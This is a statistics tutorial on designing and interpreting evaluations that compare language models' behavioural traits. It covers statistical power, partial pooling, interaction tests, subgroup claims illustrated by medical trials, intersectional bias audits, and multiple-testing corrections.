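With 20 prompts per model and rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap is about 16 points, so only a gap of more than about 31 points is significant. The observed gap of 35 points is significant by this standard, but not by every test. If the true gap is 10 points, the evaluators can get a significant result only when chance makes the observed gap at least three times as large. The table uses the bell-curve approximation to show what would happen over many repetitions.

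| True gap | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant gaps | Share in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6% | 37 points | 19% |
| 10 points | 10% | 38 points | 5% |
| 20 points | 24% | 40 points | under 1% |
| 44 points | 80% | 50 points | almost none |

Among statistically significant results, the average observed gap is nearly the same whether the true gap is 5, 10 or 20 points, because it depends largely on the size of the group. A reader who sees only a significant gap of 35 points therefore can't tell which of these true gaps produced it.

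Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a calculation by Gelman and Carlin for a study with 6% power. Significant results from such a study would overstate the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and have the wrong sign 24% of the time. The guide also describes how researchers carry the error forward when they use the inflated estimate to plan the next study. If the evaluators assumed the true gap was 35 points, they would calculate that 28 new prompts per model give 80% power. If the true gap were 10 points, those prompts would give about 12% power, and the follow-up would probably find no significant difference.

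*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), which studies models that tidy up source code reconstructed from compiled programs, reports two effects that shrank as items were added. One went from +0.054 (p = 0.021) with 12 items to −0.005 (p = 0.65) with the full set of 25. The other went from +0.031 (p = 0.034) with 12 items to +0.019 (p = 0.123) with 20. The study's power calculation was also too optimistic, because it used the variance among the first five items, and the items added later varied more.

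An effect can be real even if its estimated size is exaggerated. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) compared how coercively models played a game in English and in Turkish. It used 10 games per language, which gave 80% power only for large effects. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 were significantly less coercive in Turkish, and the estimated differences were large. But smaller effects had little chance of reaching significance, so these estimates are weak evidence of the effects' true size.

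### When 790 clips shrink to 58

The number of items in a group can also overstate how much data the evaluators have. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt and retrained a published classifier that flags TikTok videos as unsuitable for children, then audited their version to see whether it treats languages equally. Of their 790 test clips, 482 were in Vietnamese, 234 were in English and 74 had no language that the software could identify.

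A false-positive rate is the share of harmless clips that the classifier wrongly flags. There were 142 harmless clips in Vietnamese, 46 in English and 12 in the unidentified group. The largest gap was 8 percentage points, between the unidentified group, where the classifier wrongly flagged 2 of 12 clips (16.7%), and English, where it wrongly flagged 4 of 46 (8.7%).

Subasi and Chudziak had decided to count a gap as real only if it was at least 5 points and statistically significant. The 8-point gap had a p-value of 0.59, and the 95% Wilson interval for the unidentified group ran from 5% to 45%. If the classifier had wrongly flagged one clip instead of two, that group's rate would have been 8.3%, slightly below the English rate. The comparison had about 11% power, and reaching 80% would have required a gap of roughly 36 to 41 points. Because the test set was fixed, no statistical test could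 settle whether the gap was real.

Many audits would report this result as evidence that the classifier is fair. Subasi and Chudziak also looked at an earlier step, where the system cuts off long text before the classifier reads it. They could use far more of the clips there, and they found that the typical Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, significantly less than the 76% kept by the typical English clip. The missing text may make no difference to the classifier's decisions, or it may make a difference that the test set has too few harmless clips to show.

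Trait evaluations lose data in the same way whenever a score applies to only some of the prompts. For example, Ping and colleagues' measure of giving in to false claims could use only questions that a model had first answered correctly, so a model that knows less medicine provides fewer usable answers. Similarly, to learn whether A defers to doctors who are wrong, evaluators can use only the prompts in which the doctor is wrong. If that leaves 8 of 20 prompts, the smallest gap detectable with 80% power rises from 44 points to about 70. Evaluators should therefore report the number of prompts behind each rate as well as the group size.

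### Borrowing information from other groups

The best remedy for a small group is more prompts. If the evaluators can't get them, they can use the same two models' results on the other groups. Analyzing the doctor prompts alone treats a 35-point gap as being as plausible as an 8-point gap before seeing the data, which is hard to defend if the gap is between 0 and 20 points for almost every other profession. Averaging all the groups together assumes that doctors can't be different. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two, and the data determine how close it is to each.

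If the 200 prompts in the running example covered ten professions, with 20 prompts for each, the evaluators could pool the gaps in four steps.

1. They average the ten gaps. Because the groups are the same size, the average equals the overall gap of 8 points.
2. They work out how much the gaps would vary by chance alone. With unrelated scores, each gap has a standard error of about 15 points.
3. They subtract the chance variance from the observed variance of the gaps. If the ten gaps have a standard deviation of about 18 points, the variance left over is roughly 18² − 15², or about 100. The true gaps therefore have a standard deviation, or spread, of about 10 points.
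4. They move each group's gap toward the average. The weight on a group's own data is the true variance divided by the true variance plus the chance variance. For doctors it is 100/(100 + 219) ≈ 0.31, using the unrounded standard error of 14.8 points.

The pooled estimate for doctors is 8 + 0.31 × (35 − 8), or about 16 points. If the average and the spread are correct, a 95% interval around it runs from about 0 to 33 points.

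Pooling moves the estimate a long way because chance explains most of the variation between groups, so a group 27 points above average is probably there partly by luck. If the same result came from 200 doctor prompts, the chance variance would be much smaller and the pooled estimate would be about 30 points.

The spread is the weakest part of the calculation because it strongly affects the answer and ten noisy gaps give only a rough estimate of it.

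| Spread of true gaps | Weight on the doctor data | Estimated doctor gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 8 points |
| 5 points | 0.10 | 11 points |
| 10 points | 0.31 | 16 points |
| 20 points | 0.65 | 25 points |
| Unlimited | 1 | 35 points |

Methods that estimate the spread from the data in this way are called empirical Bayes. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested one such method on language models' accuracy by topic. The method moves each topic's score toward a prediction based on features such as the model's confidence and the wording of the topic, rather than toward a plain average as in the example above. The researchers repeatedly drew small samples from large tests and compared the resulting estimates with the scores on the full tests.

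On multiple-choice tests, pooling gave an average squared error about 30% lower than estimating each topic separately, and confidence intervals about 20% narrower. When every topic had the same number of questions, the typical reduction was 19% with 10 questions per topic, 16% with 20 and 14% with 50. Pooling doesn't always help. On one set of tasks with written answers, where most topics already had plenty of data, it raised the error from 0.0010 to 0.0016.

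A fully Bayesian analysis also puts a prior on the average and the spread, so the estimates for each group include the uncertainty about both. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software for this from the UK AI Security Institute. It can handle several levels, such as repeated answers within questions, questions within topics, and topics within models.

In one demonstration of HiBayES, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES estimated overall performance at about 65%, midway between the two accuracies. In the second demonstration, HiBayES and ordinary t-tests found similar differences between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The third used a test of AI agents in which models usually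 passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt. A statistical model that allowed for this pattern fit the results better than a standard one.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but these three demonstrations don't test that recommendation well. The one meant to represent scarce data still had 10 attempts per task and 11,650 observations in total. Unlike Fogliato and colleagues' experiments, none of the three compared the estimates with known true values.

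One of their suggestions, to treat two models as equivalent if the credible interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other, is risky for small groups. If model A defers on 14 of 20 prompts and model B on 2 of 3, B's interval, from 19% to 93%, contains A's. The two would count as equivalent even though B was tested on only three prompts. Showing equivalence requires a margin fixed in advance.

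Evaluators can also use the data to help decide whether to pool. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, fitted statistical models with and without pooling across five tasks. The researchers chose a pooled model based on how well each one predicted results left out of the fitting.

### Does pooling hide a group that really differs?

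Pooling makes exceptions look ordinary, which is a problem because evaluators look at subgroups to find exceptions. If A really defers to doctors 35 points more than B does, the pooled estimate will average about 16 points however many times the evaluators repeat the test with 20 prompts. Its typical error will be about 19 points, compared with 15 for the unpooled estimate.

The objection is correct for a group whose true gap is 35 points, but such a group is very rare if the spread of true gaps is 10 points. Pooling reduces the typical error from 15 points to about 5 for a group whose true gap is 8 points, and from 15 to about 8 across all groups. Evaluators can't reliably tell which kind of group they have from a large observed gap, since chance also produces large gaps.

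In *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested the objection on simulated drug trials with 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups. In one scenario, the drug worked in every subgroup except one. For that subgroup, pooling made the drug look better than it was, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 73% to 93% of the time, depending on the method and the prior, compared with 95% without pooling.

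Pooling makes a true exception look smaller, but it also makes it easier to find. In practice, researchers wouldn't know which subgroup was the exception, and would probably focus on the one with the worst result. That subgroup was the true exception in 63% to 67% of trials with pooling, but only 51% without it. Pooling helps because small subgroups often produce the worst result by chance, and their estimates are the ones it moves most. For whichever subgroup looked worst, the typical error was also much larger without pooling (0.40, against 0.23 to 0.27 with it, on the scale the researchers used).

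The choice of prior can still change the conclusion. Wolbers and colleagues reanalyzed GALLIUM, a trial of 1,202 lymphoma patients in which the new treatment reduced the hazard (the rate of disease progression or death) to 0.66 times the rate under the old one. Among low-risk patients, the hazard ratio was 1.17, which suggests harm, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.19. Pooled estimates for that group ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, all suggesting benefit. Readers of an AI evaluation also need to see the pooled and unpooled estimates side by side, and how much the pooled one changes with the prior.

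Pooling also assumes that the evaluators had no reason, before seeing the data, to expect any particular group to differ. Wolbers and colleagues suggest leaving a subgroup out of the pooling if there is a strong reason to expect a different effect, such as a biological marker that the drug targets. If B's developer had trained it to question doctors, the evaluators would have a similar reason to analyze the doctor prompts separately. Noticing afterward that the doctor gap was the largest of the ten would not be such a reason.

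## Does an effect in one group but not another show that the groups differ?

Suppose the evaluators test each group of prompts separately instead of pooling them. The 35-point gap between A and B on the 20 doctor prompts is statistically significant, and the 5-point gap on the other 180 prompts isn't. They conclude that A defers to doctors more than B does, but doesn't defer more to anyone else.

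That conclusion is about the difference between the two gaps, called the interaction, which neither test measured. The interaction is 35 − 5 = 30 points. Because the groups contain different prompts, their chance errors are independent and the variances of the two gaps add. The standard error of the interaction is therefore √(14.8² + 5.3²), or about 15.7 points.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | z | p |
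|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap on doctor prompts | 35 points | 14.8 points | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| Gap on all other prompts | 5 points | 5.3 points | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| Interaction | 30 points | 15.7 points | 1.9 | 0.06 |

Here z is the estimate divided by its standard error. The interaction's z is just below the 1.96 needed for significance. Its 95% interval runs from −1 to 61 points, so the gap with doctors could be anywhere from about the same as with everyone else to about 60 points larger.

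These figures treat A's and B's answers as unrelated. If B deferred only on doctor prompts where A also deferred, pairing the answers by prompt would lower the interaction's p-value to about 0.01. If the models mostly deferred on different doctor prompts, the p-value would be about 0.15.

### Significant next to non-significant

In *The American Statistician* in 2006, Gelman and Stern described the mistake of concluding that two groups differ because an effect is significant in only one of them. In their theoretical example, one estimate is 25 and another is 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant and the second isn't, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

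*It's not just p = 0.048 vs. p = 0.052* (2019) explains that even a large change in significance can reflect a small, non-significant change in the quantity itself, so the problem isn't only that the 0.05 threshold is arbitrary. For example, if two equally precise estimates have p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, a test of the difference between them gives p ≈ 0.28, though most readers would say that the estimates disagree.

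Such splits are common even when the true effect is the same in both groups. Two tests with 80% power, like Greenland and colleagues' two studies, will split 32% of the time. Splits are more common when the groups differ in size. Suppose A deferred 20 points more than B to every kind of user. The gap would be significant about 97% of the time on the 180 other prompts, but only 24% of the time on the 20 doctor prompts. In about 73% of repetitions, the evaluators would find a significant gap on the other prompts but not on the doctor prompts, and might wrongly conclude that doctors are an exception.

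Separate tests can also miss a real interaction. If A scores 10 points above B in one group and 10 points below B in another, and each gap has a standard error of 6 points, neither gap is significant. But the difference between the gaps is significant, at 20 points with a standard error of 8.5.

### Why interactions need so much data

Suppose the evaluators collect N answers, half from each model, and divide each model's answers equally between two prompt groups. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single score. The overall gap is the difference between two averages of N/2 scores, so its standard error is

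√( σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) ) = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four averages of N/4 scores, one for each model in each group. Its standard error is

√( 4 × σ²/(N/4) ) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice as large as the overall gap's. Halving a standard error takes four times as many answers, so evaluators need four times the sample to detect an interaction as large as the overall gap. If the interaction is half as large, they have to halve the standard error again, which takes 16 times the original sample.

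Andrew Gelman gives this derivation in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) and stresses that the 16 depends on the assumed size of interactions. The table adapts his examples to two models.

| Gap in group 1 | Gap in group 2 | Overall gap | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 15 points | 20 points | 10 points | 16 times |
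| 30 points | 10 points | 20 points | 20 points | 4 times |
| 40 points | 0 points | 20 points | 40 points | The same |

Gelman considers the first row a reasonable default, because an effect that researchers describe as general usually doesn't vary much. The third row may be realistic for some AI evaluations. If two models differ only in that one was trained to question doctors, the gap between them could be large with doctors and close to zero with everyone else.

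In the first row, an evaluation with an 80% chance of detecting the overall gap has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. When it does detect the interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

Unequal group sizes make the problem worse. If a share *f* of the prompts belongs to one group, the interaction's variance is about 1/(f(1 − f)) times the overall gap's. This factor is 4 for an even split and 11 when doctors make up a tenth of the prompts. Adding prompts from other users would hardly help, because the doctor prompts alone keep the interaction's standard error at or above 14.8 points. If the evaluators had split the 200 prompts evenly between the groups and observed the same rates, the standard error would have been 9.7 points and the 30-point interaction would have been clearly significant (z = 3.1).

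### Percentage points or odds?

Whether an interaction exists can also depend on the units. Suppose model A shows a trait in 60% of answers on one topic and 93.1% on another, and model B shows it in 50% and 90%. In percentage points, the gap between the models is 10 on the first topic and about 3 on the second, so there is an interaction of about 7 points.

Many analysts would instead use odds, the chance that an answer shows the trait divided by the chance that it doesn't. B's odds are 1 on the first topic and 9 on the second. A's odds are 1.5 and 13.5, both 1.5 times B's, so there is no interaction on this scale. Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no scores, is based on odds, so evaluators who use it adopt that scale even if they didn't intend to.

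The two scales can even give interactions in opposite directions. Simonsohn's post *Interactions in Logit Regressions: Why Positive May Mean Negative* (2017) draws attention to this result from econometrics. In Ping and colleagues' medical experiment, when the user claimed to be a physician rather than a layperson, the rate of giving in rose by 11.0 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and only 4.2 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. But the odds of giving in rose by a factor of 2.4 for DeepSeek's model and 5.9 for Qwen's.

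The better scale depends on what the reader has to decide. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, an editorial on subgroup results in medicine, notes that the absolute reduction in risk is the main consideration when a treatment is toxic or expensive. Patients at low risk can't get a large absolute reduction, even from a drug that halves their risk. Similarly, someone deciding whether a model is safe for a hospital needs the difference in percentage points, which is how many more answers in every hundred will agree with a mistaken doctor. The odds ratio is more useful for predicting the effect in a group with a very different starting rate, if evaluators have reason to think the ratio stays roughly constant.

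Some interactions remain when the scale changes. In the running example, A's rate is higher on doctor prompts than on other prompts, while B's is lower. Any rescaling that keeps the rates in order will leave A's change positive and B's negative, so the two can never be equal. For example, A's odds are 4.3 times B's on doctor prompts and 1.2 times B's on other prompts. The p-value for the interaction is 0.07 on the odds scale instead of 0.06, so the interaction could still be due to chance.

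### Aspirin and the star signs

Medical researchers learned about these mistakes from clinical trials. One of them, ISIS-2, tested a month of daily aspirin in people with suspected heart attacks. Vascular causes killed 804 of the 8,587 patients assigned aspirin and 1,016 of the 8,600 assigned a placebo, a 23% reduction that chance could not plausibly explain.

The researchers then divided the patients by star sign to show how unreliable subgroup results are. Aspirin appeared to halve mortality among Capricorns. Among Libras and Geminis together, 150 patients died with aspirin and 147 with the placebo, which suggests no benefit. Among the other ten signs, 654 died with aspirin and 869 with the placebo, a highly statistically significant difference.

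An interaction test wouldn't have prevented this mistake. If a sixth of the patients in each arm were Libras or Geminis, the test gives a z of about 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.01. But that p-value is valid only if the groups were chosen in advance. As Peto explains, the researchers looked at all 12 signs, found the least promising ones and combined them. Twelve signs make 66 possible pairs, so some pair was bound to look bad. A claim like this needs a significant interaction, but that isn't enough when researchers have searched for one.

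Another example is ISIS-1, an earlier trial of the heart drug atenolol, which appears in a table by EBCTCG, a group that pools breast cancer trials, titled *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*. For deaths on the day of the heart attack or the day after, atenolol had a significant benefit for only one star sign, Leo, with a 71% reduction in mortality. For deaths over the first week, the only sign with a significant benefit was Scorpio.

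In other cases, researchers and regulators took subgroup results seriously. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 study of 585 patients that suggested aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had recently had a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. Only 179 of the patients were women, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this use in men only and did not extend the approval to women until 1998.

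### How often do subgroup claims hold up?

In *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials* (2012), Sun, Briel and colleagues examined 207 trials from 2007 that reported subgroup analyses. In 64 of them, the researchers claimed that the treatment's effect on the main outcome differed between groups of patients. Half of those 64 trials reported an interaction test, and only six found a significant interaction. Sun and colleagues checked each claim against ten criteria, such as whether the researchers had stated the hypothesis in advance and whether related studies agreed. Of the 64 claims, 54 met four criteria or fewer. Even among the 20 claims that the trial researchers made most strongly, only three met more than five.

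Researchers rarely try to confirm subgroup findings. Of 46 findings that did have a significant interaction test, gathered from an overlapping set of trials, later trials or meta-analyses had tried to corroborate only five by 2016. None of the five attempts found a significant subgroup effect. Five attempts are too few to estimate how often such findings are false, and the follow-up studies may have had little power.

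Some subgroup findings hold up in later trials, but others do not. According to *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*, pooled data from several trials suggested that the clot-dissolving drug alteplase still works between 3 and 4.5 hours after a stroke, and a new trial, ECASS-III, confirmed this. Pooled data on another drug, glyceryl trinitrate, suggested a benefit within six hours of a stroke, but a later trial that treated patients before they reached hospital did not find one.

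Since the early 1990s, at least 30 groups have proposed criteria for judging these claims. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues reviewed these criteria in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020) and produced a questionnaire called ICEMAN. Its version for single trials has five main questions, which apply to the doctor claim with little change, although ICEMAN wasn't designed for AI evaluations.

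| ICEMAN question | Answer for the doctor claim |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the interaction? | The announcement doesn't say |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Partly: Ping and colleagues found that the gap between two models can depend on the user's claimed role |
| Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? | Not very: p is about 0.06 |
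| Did they test only a few groups, or allow for the number? | The announcement doesn't say |
| If the grouping variable is continuous, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Not applicable |

Users then rate the claim's credibility as very low (roughly, under a 25% probability that the interaction is real), low (25–50%), moderate (51–75%) or high (over 75%). The doctor claim would probably rate low, and the evaluators could raise or lower that rating by answering the two questions the announcement leaves open.

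ICEMAN gives the interaction test no more weight than its other questions and grades it against three thresholds (0.05, 0.01 and 0.005), so a claim with a borderline p-value can still be fairly credible if the rest of the evidence is good. Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary. They also doubt that anyone will be able to check whether the ratings are accurate, because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup findings.

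### When two biases only add up

AI researchers make a version of the same mistake when they study how models treat people who belong to two groups. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examines a common rule, which it calls the single-attribute criterion. Under this rule, auditors report an interaction between two attributes, such as being a woman and being Muslim, if a model's answers about people with both are further from a reference point than its answers about people with either one.

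Two separate biases can satisfy the rule by adding up. Suppose a model rates people on anxiety and depression. It rates women 3 points higher on anxiety than a reference group, and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If gender and religion don't interact, it will rate Muslim women 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression. By Pythagoras's theorem, that puts them √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference group, further than either women or Muslims are, so the rule indicates an interaction where there is none.

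Rahul and colleagues work out exactly when this happens. Let u and v be the shifts that two attributes produce, with u at least as large as v. If the shifts only add, people with both attributes are at u + v, and the rule reports an interaction when that is further away than u alone:

|u + v|² > |u|²

Expanding the left side gives |u|² + 2u·v + |v|², so the condition becomes

u·v > −|v|²/2

The product u·v is positive when the shifts point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. The rule therefore reports an interaction unless the shifts oppose each other fairly strongly. If the shifts are equal in size, it reports one at any angle below 120 degrees. When the shifts nearly cancel, the rule can miss a real interaction.

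Auditors often add a significance test, but it usually tests the wrong hypothesis. They shuffle the identity labels among the answers many times and check whether the real result is more extreme than the shuffled ones. Shuffling removes every effect of identity, so the test can only show that identity matters in some way. Similarly, the evaluators' test of the doctor gap could show that A and B differ with doctors, but not that the gap is larger there than elsewhere.

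Rahul and colleagues' alternative, Addis, works in three steps.

1. It fits a regression in which each attribute has its own effect and there are no interactions. This predicts what the answers for each combination would be if the effects only added.
2. It measures how far the actual average for each combination is from that prediction.
3. It creates 2,000 artificial datasets by keeping each prediction and randomly flipping the sign of what is left over. This preserves the separate effects but cancels any interaction. A combination counts as an interaction only if its standardized distance is larger than the largest one in 95% of the artificial datasets, which allows for the number of combinations tested.

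### Testing the tests

Rahul and colleagues compared the methods on 150 datasets they built from three models' real answers. They kept the effect of each attribute but removed all interactions, so every reported interaction was false. Each dataset had 738 combinations of two attributes.

With the shuffling test, the single-attribute criterion produced an average of 66.1 false interactions per dataset and at least one in every dataset. Addis produced an average of 0.09 false interactions per dataset and at least one in 8.7% of datasets. The researchers then planted interactions of known size.

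| Method | False interactions per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute criterion with shuffling | 66.1 | 48% |
| Single-attribute criterion with the sign-flipping test | 0.03 | 32% |
| Addis | 0.09 | 84% |

In the middle row, a better significance test almost eliminates the false positives, but the criterion still misses two-thirds of the real interactions because it measures distance from the wrong point. It does especially badly when an interaction shifts the answers at right angles to the sum of the two biases. It detected none of the small interactions of that kind, while Addis detected 53%.

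The 84% probably overstates Addis's performance because, as the researchers point out, the planted pattern copied interactions that Addis had found in real answers. When they put the whole interaction into one of the 82 questions, Addis detected 53% of the planted cases. A method that tests each question separately detected 97%, but about half of the interactions it reported were false.

All the methods did worse when the researchers rounded the answers to whole numbers, as on a real questionnaire. Rounding can itself create an interaction. Suppose the underlying score is 2.2, two attributes each add 0.2, and scores above 2.5 round up to 3. Either attribute alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2. Both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3, so the combination has an effect that neither attribute has alone.

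On rounded data, Addis reported at least one false interaction in 20% of datasets, four times its 5% target. That figure excludes combinations in which rounding alone created an interaction large enough to detect. Under the stricter count in the researchers' preregistration, which counts every reported interaction as false, the rate was 40%. The published alternatives they tried had rates of at least 73% even on the lenient count. A further check suggests that Addis was detecting real interactions that rounding had created. Whether those are errors depends on the scale the claim is about, as with percentage points and odds.

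### What the audit of 13 models found

Rahul and colleagues then wrote 10,000 descriptions of fictional Indian people, varying their gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. Thirteen open models answered personality and mental health questions about each person. On the scores for nine traits, Addis flagged interactions in an average of 3.0% of the 738 combinations, or 22 per model. The single-attribute criterion with the shuffling test flagged 7.1%, or 52 per model. Only about nine combinations per model were flagged by both methods, so the criterion missed some interactions and flagged others that were not real.

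Interactions between gender identity and sexual orientation were the largest group in every model. Models typically described queer transgender people as more extraverted and less anxious than you would expect from adding the separate effects of the two labels. The difference in anxiety was only 0.28 points on a 21-point scale, and it weakened or disappeared in most models when the researchers reworded the prompts.

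When five of the models answered questions about 5,000 new people, only about half of the reported interactions appeared again, although the strongest almost always did. A single weak interaction is therefore tentative until it is tested again, even if it passed a careful statistical test.

### Could this hide harm to small groups?

Requiring a significant interaction test before anyone can report a problem makes it hard to report problems that affect small groups. These groups rarely provide enough data to reach significance, and they are often the ones auditors most want to protect. Under this rule, a model could treat a small minority badly for years without anyone being able to report it.

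Harm doesn't require an interaction. If a model is biased against poor people and against lower-caste people, someone who is both may suffer from the two biases added together. Addis would correctly report no interaction, but that person is still worse off than someone facing only one bias. Rahul and colleagues say that their test doesn't measure harm. A hospital worried about a model that defers to doctors in 70% of answers also has reason to act, even if the model defers just as often to everyone else. An interaction test is needed only to support the claim that one group differs from another.

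A non-significant difference between a small group and another group doesn't show that the two are alike. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such small groups "unresolved" and reporting their size, the observed gap and the smallest gap the test could have detected. Auditors who suspect harm can also look for other evidence, such as which features a system uses and how it reaches its decisions. They can also accept a higher rate of false alarms to miss fewer real problems.

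Researchers have also proposed measures of fairness that work better for small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses one test for large groups and a Bayesian one for very small groups. Another approach guarantees only a minimum level of performance that every group probably receives. This makes fairness easier to estimate by lowering the standard, and *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) warns against it as morally inadequate.

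Evaluators of language models have a better option than medical researchers do, because they can write more prompts for a small group. In Rahul and colleagues' main audit, 47 combinations of caste and class had fewer than 50 people each, too few to test. The researchers therefore took descriptions of people and changed the caste from Brahmin to Dalit, the class from rich to poor, or both, leaving everything else the same. In 12 of the 13 models, the interaction between caste and class was clearly larger than in a comparison case where they expected little or none.

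## What happens when many groups, traits and models are tested?

Suppose again that the 200 prompts cover ten professions, with 20 prompts each, and that the evaluators test the gap between A and B in every profession. If the models behave alike, each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive. If the tests are also independent, the chance that all ten avoid one is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The evaluators therefore have about a 40% chance of finding at least one profession in which the models seem to differ.

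Many evaluations run more tests than that. If the evaluators score the same answers for four traits, they have 40 tests. If they add a third model, they have three pairs to compare and 120 tests.

| What the evaluators test | Tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 group | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 groups | 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 10 groups, 4 traits | 40 | 87% | 2 |
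| 10 groups, 4 traits, 3 pairs of models | 120 | over 99% | 6 |

The expected number of false positives is the same whether or not the tests are related, but the chance of getting at least one is different. Tests that share data tend to produce false positives together, so fewer evaluations contain any, and those that do contain more. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of 2,000 repetitions, which is less than the roughly 26% expected from independent tests but nearly four times the 5% that a reader would assume.

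### Testing only the largest gap

Running a single test doesn't avoid the problem if the evaluators choose it after looking at all ten gaps. If they see that doctors have the largest gap, at 35 points, and test only that one, the p-value is 0.018.

Choosing the largest gap by eye and testing only that one has the same effect as running ten tests and reporting only the lowest p-value, because the evaluators would have tested lawyers if lawyers had shown the largest gap. If the models behave alike in every profession, the chance that at least one of ten independent gaps has a p-value of 0.018 or less is 1 − 0.982^10, or about 17%.

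The evidence that doctors differ from other professions is weaker. Suppose the true gap is 8 points in all ten professions and each observed gap has a standard error of 15 points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the largest observed gap would average 8 + 1.54 × 15, or about 31 points. About 30% of the time, it would be at least 35 points, the gap observed for doctors, even with no true difference between professions.

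### Two error rates and three corrections

To correct for multiple tests, evaluators first choose a family, the set of tests across which they want to limit errors. They then choose which error rate to limit.

The **family-wise error rate** is the probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests. Holding it at 5% means that 19 families in 20 will contain no false positives. The **false discovery rate** is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when nothing is significant. A limit of 5% on this rate allows some false positives, as long as they make up no more than 5% of the significant results on average. If there are no real differences, every significant result is a false positive and the two rates are equal.

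Suppose the evaluators test five professions and get p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.021, 0.038 and 0.30. Without correction, the first four are significant.

The **Bonferroni** correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With five tests, a p-value must be 0.01 or less to pass, and only the smallest one does. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most 5%, the sum of five 1% chances, however the tests are related.

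The **Holm** procedure also limits the family-wise error rate, but it relaxes the threshold after each p-value that passes. The evaluators sort the p-values, compare the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stop at the first failure. Relaxing the threshold is safe once the smallest p-value has passed. If that result reflects a real difference, only four tests can still produce a false positive, so dividing by four is enough. If it is a false positive, the family already contains an error, and further errors don't change the family-wise rate. In the example, 0.012 passes its threshold of 0.0125, but 0.021 fails.

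The **Benjamini–Hochberg** procedure limits the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one in position *i* with 0.05 × *i*/5, finds the last one that passes, and accepts that result and all those before it. Here the last to pass is the fourth, 0.038, which is below its threshold of 0.04. If none of the five differences were real, an average of 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 p-values would fall below 0.04. The evaluators have four below it, so the 0.2 expected by chance is 5% of the number they accept.

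| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.010, passes | 0.010, passes | 0.010, passes |
| 0.012 | 0.010, fails | 0.0125, passes | 0.020, passes |
| 0.021 | 0.010, fails | 0.0167, fails | 0.030, passes |
| 0.038 | 0.010, fails | not tested | 0.040, passes |
| 0.30 | 0.010, fails | not tested | 0.050, fails |
| **Significant results** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

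Holm's method detects every difference that Bonferroni's does, with the same protection against false positives, so Bonferroni's main advantage is simplicity. The choice between Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg depends on how the findings will be used. An evaluator who will report each finding as a fact needs Holm's stricter guarantee, but Benjamini–Hochberg is enough for drawing up a list of professions to test again, where a few false positives are tolerable.

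The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some, but not all, kinds of correlated tests. It also applies to the average over many evaluations, so a particular list of 20 findings might contain no false positives or several.

### When tests share the same answers

Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary when tests overlap. If a scorer gives nearly the same scores for deference and flattery, testing both traits is almost the same as testing one, but the procedures still count two tests.

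Permutation avoids this by estimating from the data how much the tests overlap. For ten professions and four traits, it works as follows.

1. The evaluators compute z for each of the 40 gaps, ignoring its sign.
2. For each prompt, they toss a coin. If it lands heads, they swap A's answer with B's, moving all four trait scores together.
3. They recompute the 40 values of z and record the largest.
4. They repeat the previous two steps several thousand times. The corrected p-value for a gap is the share of repetitions in which the largest z was at least as big as that gap's original z.

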